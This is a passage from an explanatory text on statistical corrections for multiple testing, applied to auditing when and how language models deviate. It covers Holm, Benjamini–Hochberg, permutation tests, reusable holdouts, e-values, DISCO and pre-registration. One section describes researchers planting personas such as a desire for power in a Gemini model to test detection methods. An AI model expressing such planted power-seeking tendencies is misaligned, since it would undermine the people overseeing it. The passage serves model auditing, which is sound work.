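Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on this without weakening the guarantee against false positives. The developers compare the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Here the third p-value, 0.012, exceeds 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so they again report two. If it had been 0.006, they would have reported three with Holm's method but still two with Bonferroni.

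Even though the threshold relaxes along the way, the chance of making any false discovery is at most α. Suppose that m₀ of the features make no difference. By the union bound, there is at least a 1 − α chance that all their p-values are above α/m₀. In that case, if the developers reach the first of these features, they have passed at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most α/m₀ and the feature fails. They therefore stop before making a false discovery.

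Holm concluded that anyone using Bonferroni should use his method instead. In one of his examples, four of ten features have no effect, four have a large effect and two have a moderate one. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, while Holm's method detects both 57% of the time. The gain is negligible when only a few of very many features have an effect, because the threshold then hardly changes.

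For all 34,280 slices that combine up to three features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/34,280, or about 1.5 × 10^−6. Feature A, the length of the prompt, has a p-value below 10^−40 and passes. Feature B, the question mark, fails because its p-value of 0.006 is about 4,000 times the threshold. It would fail even if the developers had tested only the 30 single features, and would pass only if they had tested eight or fewer.

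### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure keeps the FDR at or below a chosen level q. The developers compare the i-th smallest p-value with a threshold of i × q/m and find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. They report that feature and every feature with a smaller p-value, even those that miss their own thresholds. In the table, the fourth p-value is the last to pass, so they report four features. If the third p-value had been 0.017, it would have missed its threshold of 0.015, but the developers would still have reported it because the fourth passes.

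The procedure makes more sense as an estimate. If the developers report every p-value up to some threshold t, they should expect at most m × t false discoveries. Dividing this by the number of features they report, R(t), gives a rough estimate of the false share:

m × t / R(t).

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure reports as many features as possible while keeping this estimate at or below q. For t = 0.018, the estimate is 0.18/4, or 4.5%. Reporting all six features with p-values below 0.05 would require t = 0.045, which gives 0.45/6, or 7.5%.

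Benjamini and Hochberg apply their procedure to a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 421 patients. The trial's researchers reported that one treatment lowered deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095, but this was one of 15 comparisons of patient outcomes after treatment. The result fails the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. It has the fourth-smallest p-value, for which the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.013, so it passes under their procedure. Benjamini and Hochberg write that the claim now has appropriate support. That is slightly generous, because the 5% limit on false positives applies on average across the results that pass, and the result on deaths had the weakest evidence of the four that did.

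The FDR can also mislead when many slices describe the same tendency. Suppose again that only length matters and that it is unrelated to the other features. Of the 34,280 slices, 3,366 have a condition on length. If 2,000 of these had tiny p-values, the threshold would rise enough for about 95 slices unrelated to length to pass too. The list would meet the 5% target, but the 2,000 correct entries would all describe one tendency, while the 95 false ones could look like dozens of different ones. If developers set aside every slice that involves length, only false discoveries would be left to study.

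The developers may find little even when they control the FDR. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, tried to identify which documents a language model had been trained on. The null hypothesis for each document was that the training data did not include it. In one experiment, they used collections of scientific papers, half of them from the training data. A single test of a whole collection detected a difference from papers outside the training data for about 75% of collections of 30 papers and for all collections of 100. Yet Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10% identified fewer than 10% of the training papers. Similarly, the developers might learn from one overall test that the deviations are not slips but still be unable to say which features are responsible.

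When many features matter, Benjamini–Hochberg is stricter than it has to be. If half of the features matter, for example, it keeps the FDR below q/2. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, uses e-values, an alternative to p-values, to build a version that never reports fewer discoveries and sometimes reports more. On one dataset with 7,128 tests, it reports 1,275 discoveries instead of 1,249. On the heart-attack trial, both versions report four. The gain is largest when many null hypotheses are false, so it would probably be small for the developers.

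### When the tests are related

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but slices overlap, so their tests are usually dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended the proof to a form of positive dependence. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) puts the condition in plain words: a small p-value for a feature that makes no difference must not make small p-values for the other features less likely.

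The slices for long prompts and for long prompts containing code probably meet this condition, because they share many prompts. Other slices may not. There are only 500 deviations, so if French prompts happen to have more than expected, fewer are left for English prompts. The proof also works best for tests that look for a difference in one direction. The developers' tests count differences in either direction, and Benjamini and Yekutieli left open how far the proof extends to such tests.

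They also offer a version that is valid for any kind of dependence. It replaces q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).

For ten features the sum is 2.93, so the thresholds in the table shrink to 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051 and so on. Only the first feature passes, which is fewer than with Bonferroni, even though Bonferroni also allows any dependence between the tests and gives a stronger guarantee. For 34,280 slices the sum is about 11, so this version is more lenient than Bonferroni only from the 12th-smallest p-value onward.

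Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves consider the adjustment unnecessary in most cases. Goeman notes that positive dependence is sufficient but not necessary, and that the ordinary procedure seems to work for many distributions that violate it. The developers could reasonably use the ordinary procedure for a list of candidates, but a permutation test would be better if they needed a guarantee.

### Shuffling the deviations

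A permutation test uses the developers' own data to simulate what chance can produce. Its best-known form for many tests is the max-T rule, from work by Peter Westfall and Stanley Young:

1. Calculate z for each of the 34,280 slices.
2. Shuffle the 500 deviations at random among the 10,000 prompts, leaving the features of each prompt unchanged.
3. Calculate z for every slice again and record only the largest absolute value.
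4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999 times.

After a shuffle, no feature has any real connection to the deviations, so the recorded values show how strong the best result of the whole search can look by luck. The corrected p-value for a slice is

(1 + number of shuffles with a recorded value at least as large as the slice's |z|) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The developers report the slices for which this is at most 0.05. The brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its largest chance value exceeds the threshold. Controlling the largest value therefore controls the family-wise error rate. Making 10,000 passes through the slices would take about an hour, at a third of a second per pass.

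The max-T rule accounts for overlap between features. If two features were present in exactly the same prompts, Bonferroni would count them as two tests, but in a shuffle both slices would always receive the same deviations, so the second could never raise the recorded maximum. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, no other single-step method with the same family-wise error rate can be more powerful. The proof assumes that few effects are real and that only tests within the same block depend on each other.

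The gain over Bonferroni may still be modest. Suppose the slices overlap so much that the 34,280 tests behave like 5,000 independent ones. For a slice of 1,000 prompts, the smallest significant difference would be 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 under Bonferroni.

It matters more that the developers record z rather than the raw difference in deviation rates. When thousands of slices have only about 50 prompts each, the largest raw difference in a shuffle will typically be 15 points or more. Feature A's 10-point difference would then look unremarkable, even though its z of 13.8 is far larger than any z a shuffle would produce.

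Shuffling is a fair comparison only if every assignment of outcomes to prompts was equally likely under the null hypothesis, a condition called exchangeability. If 50 prompts are near-copies that succeed or fail together, shuffling scatters their outcomes, which makes chance differences look smaller than they are. The developers would have to keep those outcomes together when shuffling. Exchangeability also fails if the attribution predicts a 14% deviation rate for some prompts and 4% for others. The developers could then shuffle only among prompts with the same prediction.

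Niu and colleagues obtained p-values by comparing each document with documents they knew were not in the training data. For a set of medical questions and answers, they tried a comparison group with too many long answers. When only 10% of the documents under test came from the training data, the share of false discoveries exceeded their 10% target.

Shuffling all the deviations also simulates the case where no feature matters. *Measurement Under Selection* cautions that when some features do matter, the max-T rule needs further assumptions to control false positives among the rest.

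### JANUS and its decoys

The same paper proposes a procedure called JANUS, which shuffles features instead of errors. The auditors fix a list of L yes/no features and split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout for checking. In the discovery set, they calculate the difference in error rate for each feature. They then create K decoys, each by picking one of the features at random and shuffling its yes/no values among the examples. A decoy covers as many examples as the original feature, but any relation it has to the errors is due to chance.

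For any threshold τ, JANUS estimates the share of false discoveries as

(L / K) × (decoys with a difference of at least τ) / (real features with a difference of at least τ).

This is essentially the ratio m × t / R(t) from Benjamini–Hochberg, with t estimated from the decoys. JANUS sets its cutoff at the smallest observed difference for which this ratio is at most 10%. With ten features and 200 decoys, six features can pass together if at most 12 decoys do, because (10/200) × 12/6 = 10%.

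Features that pass then go to the holdout. JANUS confirms a feature if both groups have enough examples there, the same group still has the higher error rate, and the difference is at least ten percentage points. The ten-point minimum is not a significance test.

The team first tried JANUS on 160 questions, half of which they had deliberately made harder. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to find a project's renewal code in a set of linked tables. In the easier half, one table listed the code for each project. In the harder half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. Its error rate was 65% with these long chains and 7.5% without them. Several wrong answers were vendor or subsidiary names from partway along the chain.

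JANUS confirmed six of ten features. One was having the needed rows near the ends of their tables, which was associated with a lower error rate. The other five were long chains and four combinations that included them, so all five may reflect one tendency. For example, one confirmed combination, a long chain and distracting rows with similar names, had an error rate of 62.5%, compared with 27.5% for all other questions. But the published rates imply 25 errors in the 40 long-chain questions with such rows and 27 in the 40 without them, so the distracting rows did not visibly contribute to the difference.

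JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks. The team tested seven features on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts, and 41 features on 115 of the shorter examples from LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents. SliceLine, Sagadeeva and Boehm's search program, still returned slices with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue, where the overall rate was 44%, and up to 93% on LongBench v2, where the overall rate was 51%.

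A separate analysis of LongBench v2 with 34 features shows why a correction was needed. In the discovery set, examples with a high density of entity names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others (p = 0.008). Correcting for 34 features raises the p-value to 0.28. In the holdout set, the difference shrank to five percentage points.

The team also ran standard tests with the same data and holdout rule. On the table questions, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six features as JANUS. At 5% it selected two, the max-T rule selected three, and uncorrected tests at 5% selected four. All of these features passed the holdout. No method selected anything on the public benchmarks. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected more features than the uncorrected tests because, with six of ten features passing, its p-value threshold is 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the uncorrected tests.

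To measure false reports, the team shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every confirmed feature was false by construction. To measure power, they simulated data of the same size in which one feature really raised the error rate. The table gives the results after the holdout check:

| | Table questions | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
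| False report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| JANUS confirms a real 5-point difference | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| JANUS confirms a real 10-point difference | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| JANUS confirms a real 15-point difference | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

Before the holdout check, JANUS selected at least one false feature in 23% of the LongBench v2 shuffles, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg, mainly, it seems, because it used only 100 decoys for 41 features. A single feature passes if its difference exceeds every decoy's. If no feature matters, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to a real feature about 29% of the time (41/141), and somewhat less often when features overlap. With 1,000 decoys, the rate of false selections fell to 9.8%, and the rate of false reports after the holdout check fell to 3.7%.

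Because power was low, the empty results on the benchmarks are only weak evidence about whether Claude Haiku 4.5 has tendencies there. For JANUS to confirm a real difference 80% of the time, the difference had to be about 36 points in an audit the size of the first two and about 46 points in one the size of LongBench v2. Even a positive result on LongBench v2 would have been doubtful. If one feature had a real effect of 15 points and the others had none, JANUS would have confirmed the real one about 4% of the time and a false one about 8% of the time, so a confirmed feature would more likely have been false than true. This comparison is rough because the power simulation assumed that each feature was independent of the others and present in half of the examples.

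Actual power on LongBench v2 may have been even lower. JANUS compares raw differences, and a slice of this benchmark needed only three examples in each half of the data. Three random examples are all right or all wrong about a quarter of the time, which gives a difference of more than 50 points. Decoys made from such small slices raise the threshold for all the other features.

The team does not claim that JANUS is better than Benjamini–Hochberg. For a fixed list of yes/no features, permutation p-values are easy to calculate, and using them with Benjamini–Hochberg produced fewer false reports in all three audits. The ten-point minimum in the holdout would also be a poor choice for the fictional assistant, which deviates on only 5% of prompts. If feature A's true difference were exactly ten points, feature A would fail the holdout check about half the time, no matter how many prompts the developers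 collected. With a large holdout, feature B would almost never pass, even if its two-point difference were real.

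## Corrections when the search adapts to what it finds

The corrections described so far need a list that the developers wrote before looking at the deviations, but real searches rarely follow one. For example, developers might notice that prompts ending in a question mark have a high deviation rate, look within that group, see that prompts containing code seem worse, and then look within those. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The reusable holdout* (2015) that the theory behind false-discovery corrections assumes a procedure fixed before the data are gathered.

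Counting the tests that the developers actually ran does not fix this. Suppose feature B, the question mark, has no effect, but its 1,000 prompts happen to have 68 deviations, where 50 would be normal. Half of those prompts contain code, which also has no effect. Because that half comes from a slice with extra deviations, it should have about 34 instead of 25, and its p-value will be below 0.05 nearly half the time. The Bonferroni correction relies on this happening only 5% of the time.

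If the search can only move between combinations of 30 known features, the developers can correct for all 34,280 slices they might have reached, however few they tested. This correction is valid no matter how they chose which slices to test. But if the next idea can be any sentence in ordinary language, they can't count the possible slices and so can't correct this way.

### Holdouts and how they wear out

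The usual remedy is to search half of the 10,000 prompts and hold out the other half. An ordinary p-value is valid for the first test on the held-out prompts.

A holdout can become an unreliable check when developers use it a second time. If feature B fails in the holdout, the developers may notice that short questions caused the failure, restrict the feature to long questions and test again on the same data. They have then chosen the revised feature partly by using the data meant to check it.

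Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who uses the same holdout data to choose attributes and to test the result. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled every example at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in one half of the data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, because each attribute had a small accidental correlation with the label there and the classifier combined hundreds of them. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of the two parts of the data, would not have solved the problem.

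Machine-learning competitions have the same weakness, as Hardt (2015) explains in a blog post. Teams submit a model, see its score on a hidden dataset, adjust the model and submit again. Their scores can keep rising even when the models get no better.

One defense is to limit how much the developers learn from each check. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a companion paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), works this out. If the developers have received k yes/no answers from the holdout, those answers could lead them to at most 2^k different next tests. To correct for this, they can divide their threshold by 2^k, by the union bound. After ten answers, the threshold is 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In a holdout of 5,000, feature A, the length of the prompt, would pass even after 30 answers, but feature B could easily fail after one.

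The correction is smaller if most checks succeed. There are about 10^30 possible sequences of 100 yes/no answers, but only 166,751 of them have at most three failures. Developers who agree to stop after the third failure can therefore run many more checks.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst asks about the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. Thresholdout then does the following:

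1. It calculates the average in the training data and in the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any individual in it. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual holdout examples cannot tailor a hypothesis to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of the holdout's size.

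In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. When 20 of the attributes had a real but weak relation to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Those settings would be too coarse for the fictional assistant's developers. The threshold was 0.04, and it applies to averages over the whole dataset. Long prompts that cause deviations make up 1.4% of all prompts and would make up 0.5% if length made no difference, so feature A changes such an average by only 0.009. Thresholdout would therefore return the training figure for a slice like this whether or not the effect was real. A smaller threshold would need a larger holdout.

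Developers of an AI system can often take the simpler option of sending it new prompts. This keeps each p-value valid, but they still have to account for how many tests they run, and they may not know that number until they stop.

### An error budget

Slice Finder, the search program of Chung and colleagues, corrects for adaptive searching with alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced in *Alpha-Investing* (2008). The developers start with an allowance for false positives. Each test uses up part of it, and a significant result adds to it.

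*Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the formulas. A failed test at threshold a costs a/(1 − a), and a discovery can earn as much as the target error rate α. With α = 0.05 and a common starting budget of α(1 − α), a search could go like this:

| Test | Threshold | Result | Budget afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.0475 |
| 1 | 0.01 | Nothing | 0.0374 |
| 2 | 0.01 | Nothing | 0.0273 |
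| 3 | 0.01 | Discovery | 0.0773 |
| 4 | 0.02 | Nothing | 0.0569 |

The developers can choose each feature and threshold based on all earlier results. But the order matters, because four failures at the start would leave only 0.0071, too little for another test at 0.01. They should begin with the features they find most plausible.

They could also abuse the scheme by testing one strong tendency under many names. "Over 500 words", "over 510 words" and "over 520 words" would probably all count as discoveries, and each would earn another 0.05 to use in testing doubtful ideas. As with Benjamini–Hochberg, these repeats would allow more unrelated false discoveries.

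Alpha-investing limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries (plus a small constant). This is a weaker guarantee than controlling the FDR, which is the expected value of the ratio itself. Suppose half of all audits report 99 real tendencies and the other half report a single false one. The FDR is 50%, because half of the audits report only false discoveries and the rest report none. But the average audit has 0.5 false discoveries out of 50, so the measure that alpha-investing limits is about 1%.

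*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that alpha-investing is not generally guaranteed to control the FDR itself and proposes two methods that are, LOND and LORD. LORD sets each threshold based on how long ago the previous discoveries occurred. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built LORD into software for AI systems that test one hypothesis after another. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, testing everything at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41%. LORD kept it near 1%, well below the 5% target, which suggests it also missed some real discoveries.

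All these methods need valid p-values. Dwork and colleagues doubt that p-values usually stay valid when the analyst chooses each test based on earlier ones on the same data. Sargsyan therefore gives every hypothesis its own set of validation examples. Sargsyan also built a sandbox that runs code written by a language model without the validation files present. A model might otherwise train on those files by mistake, and no correction could then make the p-value valid.

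### Evidence as winnings

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to get one is to bet against the null hypothesis. The developers start with $1 and bet that long prompts cause more deviations than the 5% the attribution allows. The bet must be fair if the true rate is 5%. For example, each deviation could multiply their money by 2.8 and each prompt without one by about 0.905, because 0.05 × 2.8 + 0.95 × 0.905 ≈ 1.

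The researchers end up with about $350 if 14 of 100 new long prompts cause deviations, but only about one cent if five do. When the null hypothesis is true, they have at most a 1/350 chance of ever reaching $350, so reaching a large sum is strong evidence against it.

E-values suit an adaptive search because the developers can look at their money after each round and decide whether to continue. If they do, they bet what they have on the next batch of new prompts, so the e-values of successive rounds multiply. Ordinary p-values do not allow the developers to decide when to stop based on the results so far. If they recalculated a p-value after each of five equal batches and stopped as soon as it fell below 0.05, their risk of a false discovery would be about 14%.

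The developers can also turn a p-value into an e-value. *E-values* (2019) gives the formula

E = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that they must choose in advance. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of κ × p^(κ − 1) over that range is exactly 1. The bet is therefore fair.

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives E = 0.5 × 10 = 5, and three such rounds multiply to 125. A p-value above 0.25 gives an E below 1, which shrinks the running product, and the worst possible result, p = 1, halves it. A smaller κ raises E for very small p-values and lowers it for larger ones. With κ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.0001 gives almost 400 instead of 50, but a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.19 instead of 0.71.

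This flexibility weakens the evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses a similar formula to convert a p-value of 0.01 to an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11. The e-value of 125 from three rounds corresponds to a p-value of 0.008. If the developers had committed to exactly three rounds, they could have combined the three p-values by Fisher's method, a standard formula, and obtained about 0.0001.

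### From e-values to a list

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version, e-BH, ranks the hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest. With K hypotheses and a target FDR of α, it finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (α × k),

and reports the top k. With 20 hypotheses and a target of 10%, one hypothesis alone needs an e-value of 200. But if two both reach 100, both pass, and so do four that all reach 50. The 125 from the three rounds above would therefore need company.

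To prove this, let R be the number of reported hypotheses. Each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false discovery adds 1/R, and therefore at most αE/K, to the false share of the list. When a null hypothesis is true, E averages at most 1, so each true null adds at most α/K on average. There are at most K true nulls, so the FDR is at most α.

The proof only adds up averages, so it holds for any dependence between the tests, without the stricter thresholds that Benjamini and Yekutieli's version for p-values needs. But *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that e-BH's actual FDR is often far below the target, so it misses real effects that a less cautious method would report.

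### DISCO

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind applied these tools to AI systems in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They define a behavior as a pattern that a statistical test can check, rather than a striking example. A null hypothesis might be that the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarize a famous novel. A behavior discovery algorithm can send the model a limited number of queries and must return the null hypotheses it rejects.

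The team gave language models and image generators five tasks:

- when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English for the same dish;
- when it answers without hedging words;
- when it draws cats of one color disproportionately often;
- when it draws right-handed people disproportionately often;
- when it correctly mirrors a visual pattern.

They first tried five kinds of auditor that rely on a language model's judgment and use no statistical test. One queries the target model about its behavior, while another, the investigator agent, keeps a research log and chooses new queries based on earlier results. Their average FDRs across the tasks ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%. Individual results varied more, and an auditor that searched for edge cases had an FDR of only 8% on one version of the recipe task.

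The team then let each auditor use half its queries to find hypotheses and used the other half to test them on new outputs, applying e-BH with a target FDR of 10%. The average FDR fell to around the target or below, although some auditors still exceeded 20% on the handedness task. The team suspects some of those auditors' hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

This reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Some of that loss probably came from the search having half as many queries. Some of the lost discoveries may also have been false, because the team counted a discovery as true if it passed a later test at 0.05, and up to 5% of false ones pass such a test. On the text tasks, the auditor that questioned the target reported 7.5 behaviors per run, about seven of them false, so up to a third of the discoveries counted as true, which averaged one per run, could have been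 luck.

Another reason for low power is that e-BH needs K in advance. If an auditor might test up to 60 hypotheses but tests only 20, a single discovery needs an e-value of 600 instead of 200. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the number it actually tested. It works in rounds:

1. A language model, the selector, proposes a new hypothesis or picks one from an earlier round.
2. DISCO sends the target a batch of new queries about it and calculates a p-value.
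3. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
4. In the main experiments, it stops testing a hypothesis when the total reaches 50, falls below 0.99, or has gone through three rounds.
5. When the queries run out, it applies e-BH to all the totals.

Using the actual K is risky if the selector can see the results. Suppose the selector stops proposing new hypotheses whenever one of them gets a large e-value by chance. K will then be small, and the threshold low, exactly when a false hypothesis is most likely to pass. The proof above fails here because it treats K as a fixed number.

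DISCO therefore hides the target's answers and the exact totals from the selector. The selector receives the earlier hypotheses, how often DISCO has tested each one, and whether each one's total is low, in between or at least 50. As long as a false hypothesis's total stays within one of these ranges, how high it happens to be by chance cannot affect how many other hypotheses the selector proposes.

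A false hypothesis can still reach 50, but with κ = 0.5 this happens within three rounds less than once in 1,000 times. The team calculated a risk of about 3% per run that at least one false hypothesis does so, so they expect the guarantee to hold in about 97% of runs.

The table compares DISCO with the investigator agent and two other methods that bet in rounds. One uses the maximum possible K, and the other reports any hypothesis whose e-value exceeds 10, however many it tests.

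| | True discoveries, text tasks | FDR, text | True discoveries, image tasks | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Rounds of betting, maximum K | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | under 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | under 1% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Rounds of betting, no correction | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO more than made up for the lost discoveries on average, but on the mirroring task it found only one true behavior per run, while the investigator agent without e-BH found more than two. DISCO also does not require its discoveries to be distinct, so these counts do not measure how many different tendencies it found. The 13 true discoveries per run on the handedness task may largely describe the same habit.

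The last row of the table shows that the same kind of search had an equally low FDR without any correction for the number of hypotheses, probably because the language models proposed many true ones. In a simulation where real behaviors were sparse, the uncorrected method exceeded its target FDR and DISCO did not. The experiments on real models are therefore good evidence that repeated testing on new outputs prevents false discoveries, but weak evidence that e-BH was also needed.

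In another version of DISCO, the selector sees everything, which requires a stricter final threshold. This version found 5.3 true behaviors on the text tasks, compared with 8.9 for the version that hides details from the selector, so hiding them does not seem to have done much harm.

No list of true behaviors exists for these models, so the team estimated the FDR by retesting every reported behavior with 100 new queries. If a null hypothesis is true, its new p-value is above 0.5 half the time, while a real behavior should rarely produce such a value. Doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share of false discoveries. If three of ten reported behaviors had new p-values above 0.5, the estimate would be 60%.

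A behavior that replicates in this way may still depend on how the team generated its prompts, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge. DISCO also assumes that the analyst knows how the p-values behave under the null hypothesis, and that each answer depends only on the current query. The second assumption would fail if the model remembered earlier conversations or the company updated it during the audit.

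### One hypothesis per group of prompts

The developers can avoid much of this complexity by fixing the number of hypotheses but leaving their content open. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, which compares a model before and after a change.

Their pipeline sorts the prompts into groups with similar topics and has both versions of the model answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the two versions differ. A second language model then receives the hypothesis and answers to other prompts from the same group. Without being told which version wrote each answer, it scores how well each one fits the description of one version or the other. If the scores separate the two versions, the hypothesis gets a low p-value.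 The pipeline applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% across all the groups. The number of groups does not depend on the answers, so the ordinary procedure needs no adjustment, except possibly for dependence between the tests.

As a check, Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas, such as being a Buddhist or wanting power, by adding an instruction to one copy of a Gemini model. They then looked for each persona using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts produced a validated hypothesis that named the planted persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. The share was lowest, at 10%, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when told to, and highest, at 88%, for a desire to influence the world.

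Almost every group produced a validated hypothesis, but about a third did so without naming the persona. Most of these groups' hypotheses described related but vaguer traits. Pope and colleagues stress that a validated hypothesis helps tell the two versions apart but need not be accurate in every part. A long description can pass because of a single correct clause.

The team also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The pipeline validated no differences on 135 groups of persona prompts, but it validated about 10 of 50 hypotheses on unfinished Wikipedia sentences from the BOLD dataset. The altered model more often left the sentence incomplete or got facts wrong. A search with persona prompts alone would have missed this side effect.

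The zero result does not rule out small changes in the model's persona. For the validated BOLD hypotheses, the second model scored the right version as the better fit in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With 135 hypotheses and 400 judgments for each, a single difference on the persona prompts needed almost 60% to pass. One difference as large as the typical BOLD difference would therefore have failed, although several of that size would have passed together.

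The BOLD result also depends heavily on the model that does the scoring. When the team repeated the analysis of the altered Llama with two other scoring models, they validated an average of one hypothesis with one scorer and two with the other across all three prompt collections, compared with ten with the original scorer. The original differences may still be real, because a scorer that cannot detect a difference is unlikely to confirm it. Developers who get an empty list from such a pipeline should therefore try a better scorer before concluding that nothing has changed.

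## Fixing the analysis in advance

In 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce showed how easily a sample produces meaningless patterns. His essay "The Order of Nature", reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), takes the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who died at 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three, and so does the first digit raised to the power of the second. The prime factors of each age, with one included, add up to a multiple of three.

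About 37% of two-digit numbers have the first property. If all two-digit ages were equally likely, the ages of five random poets would all have it less than 1% of the time. That would be significant if Peirce had predicted it, but he picked the property because these five ages had it, and he notes that one could find such coincidences endlessly. A sixth poet's age would still have only about a 37% chance of having it.

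Peirce's solution was to name the property before drawing the sample. If the sample is random, the property should be about as common in the whole class as in the sample, because nobody chose it to fit the sample. If someone first notices a property in the sample, it is only a hypothesis, and they need a second sample to test it. The fictional assistant's developers can use the 10,000 prompts to form the hypothesis that question marks matter (feature B), but they need new prompts to test it.

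Peirce also allowed people to name several properties and check them all in one sample, but they should then be less confident that every conclusion is right. He was almost as lenient about properties that anyone studying the subject would be sure to check. Prompt length might qualify, but people could disagree about that, as they could about Cournot's natural divisions. Developers can avoid arguing about what they would have checked by writing down their list in advance.

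### Pre-registration and holdouts

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the data that will test them. Researchers usually upload the document to a public repository that records the date. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, traces the practice to clinical trial registries in the 1960s, which were originally meant to help doctors recruit patients. Some journals now provisionally accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results.

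A holdout supplies fresh data, but developers still need pre-registration to limit the analyst's choices. Suppose they set aside 5,000 prompts but don't decide in advance whether refusals count as deviations. They could then try both definitions on the holdout and report the better result. Maziarz cites a simulation in which five such choices, all common in psychology, raised the risk of a false positive from 5% to over 60%, and fresh data would not have prevented that increase.

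Conversely, if the developers registered a precise test of feature B but ran it on the original 10,000 prompts, they would get the same p-value of 0.006 again, so registering the test would add no evidence.

### What a plan has to settle

A plan for testing feature B might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of the assistant, with its system prompt and sampling settings |
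| Source of prompts | A random sample of next month's user prompts without near-copies, half of them ending with a question mark |
| Feature and cutoff | The last character, ignoring spaces, is a question mark |
| Deviation | The assistant does not carry out the request as stated; refusals count, and garbled answers get one retry |
| Grader | A named version of a language model, with fixed instructions that don't mention the hypothesis |
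| Sample size | 16,000 prompts, with one answer each |
| Test | A two-proportion z-test at the 5% level, counting differences in either direction |
| Correction | None for a single feature; Holm's method if there are more |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after grading all the answers |

If the developers register "long prompts" without a numerical cutoff, they can still choose between 400, 500 and 600 words after seeing which works best.

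Searches tend to exaggerate differences, so the sample should be large enough to detect a smaller difference than the one observed. Feature B's observed difference was two percentage points, so the developers might plan for a true difference of one. With only a tenth of the prompts ending in a question mark, they would need about 43,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they make sure that half of the prompts end in one, 16,000 are enough. For Feature A, the length of the prompt, about 760 prompts, half of them long, would be enough even if the true difference is five points instead of the observed ten.

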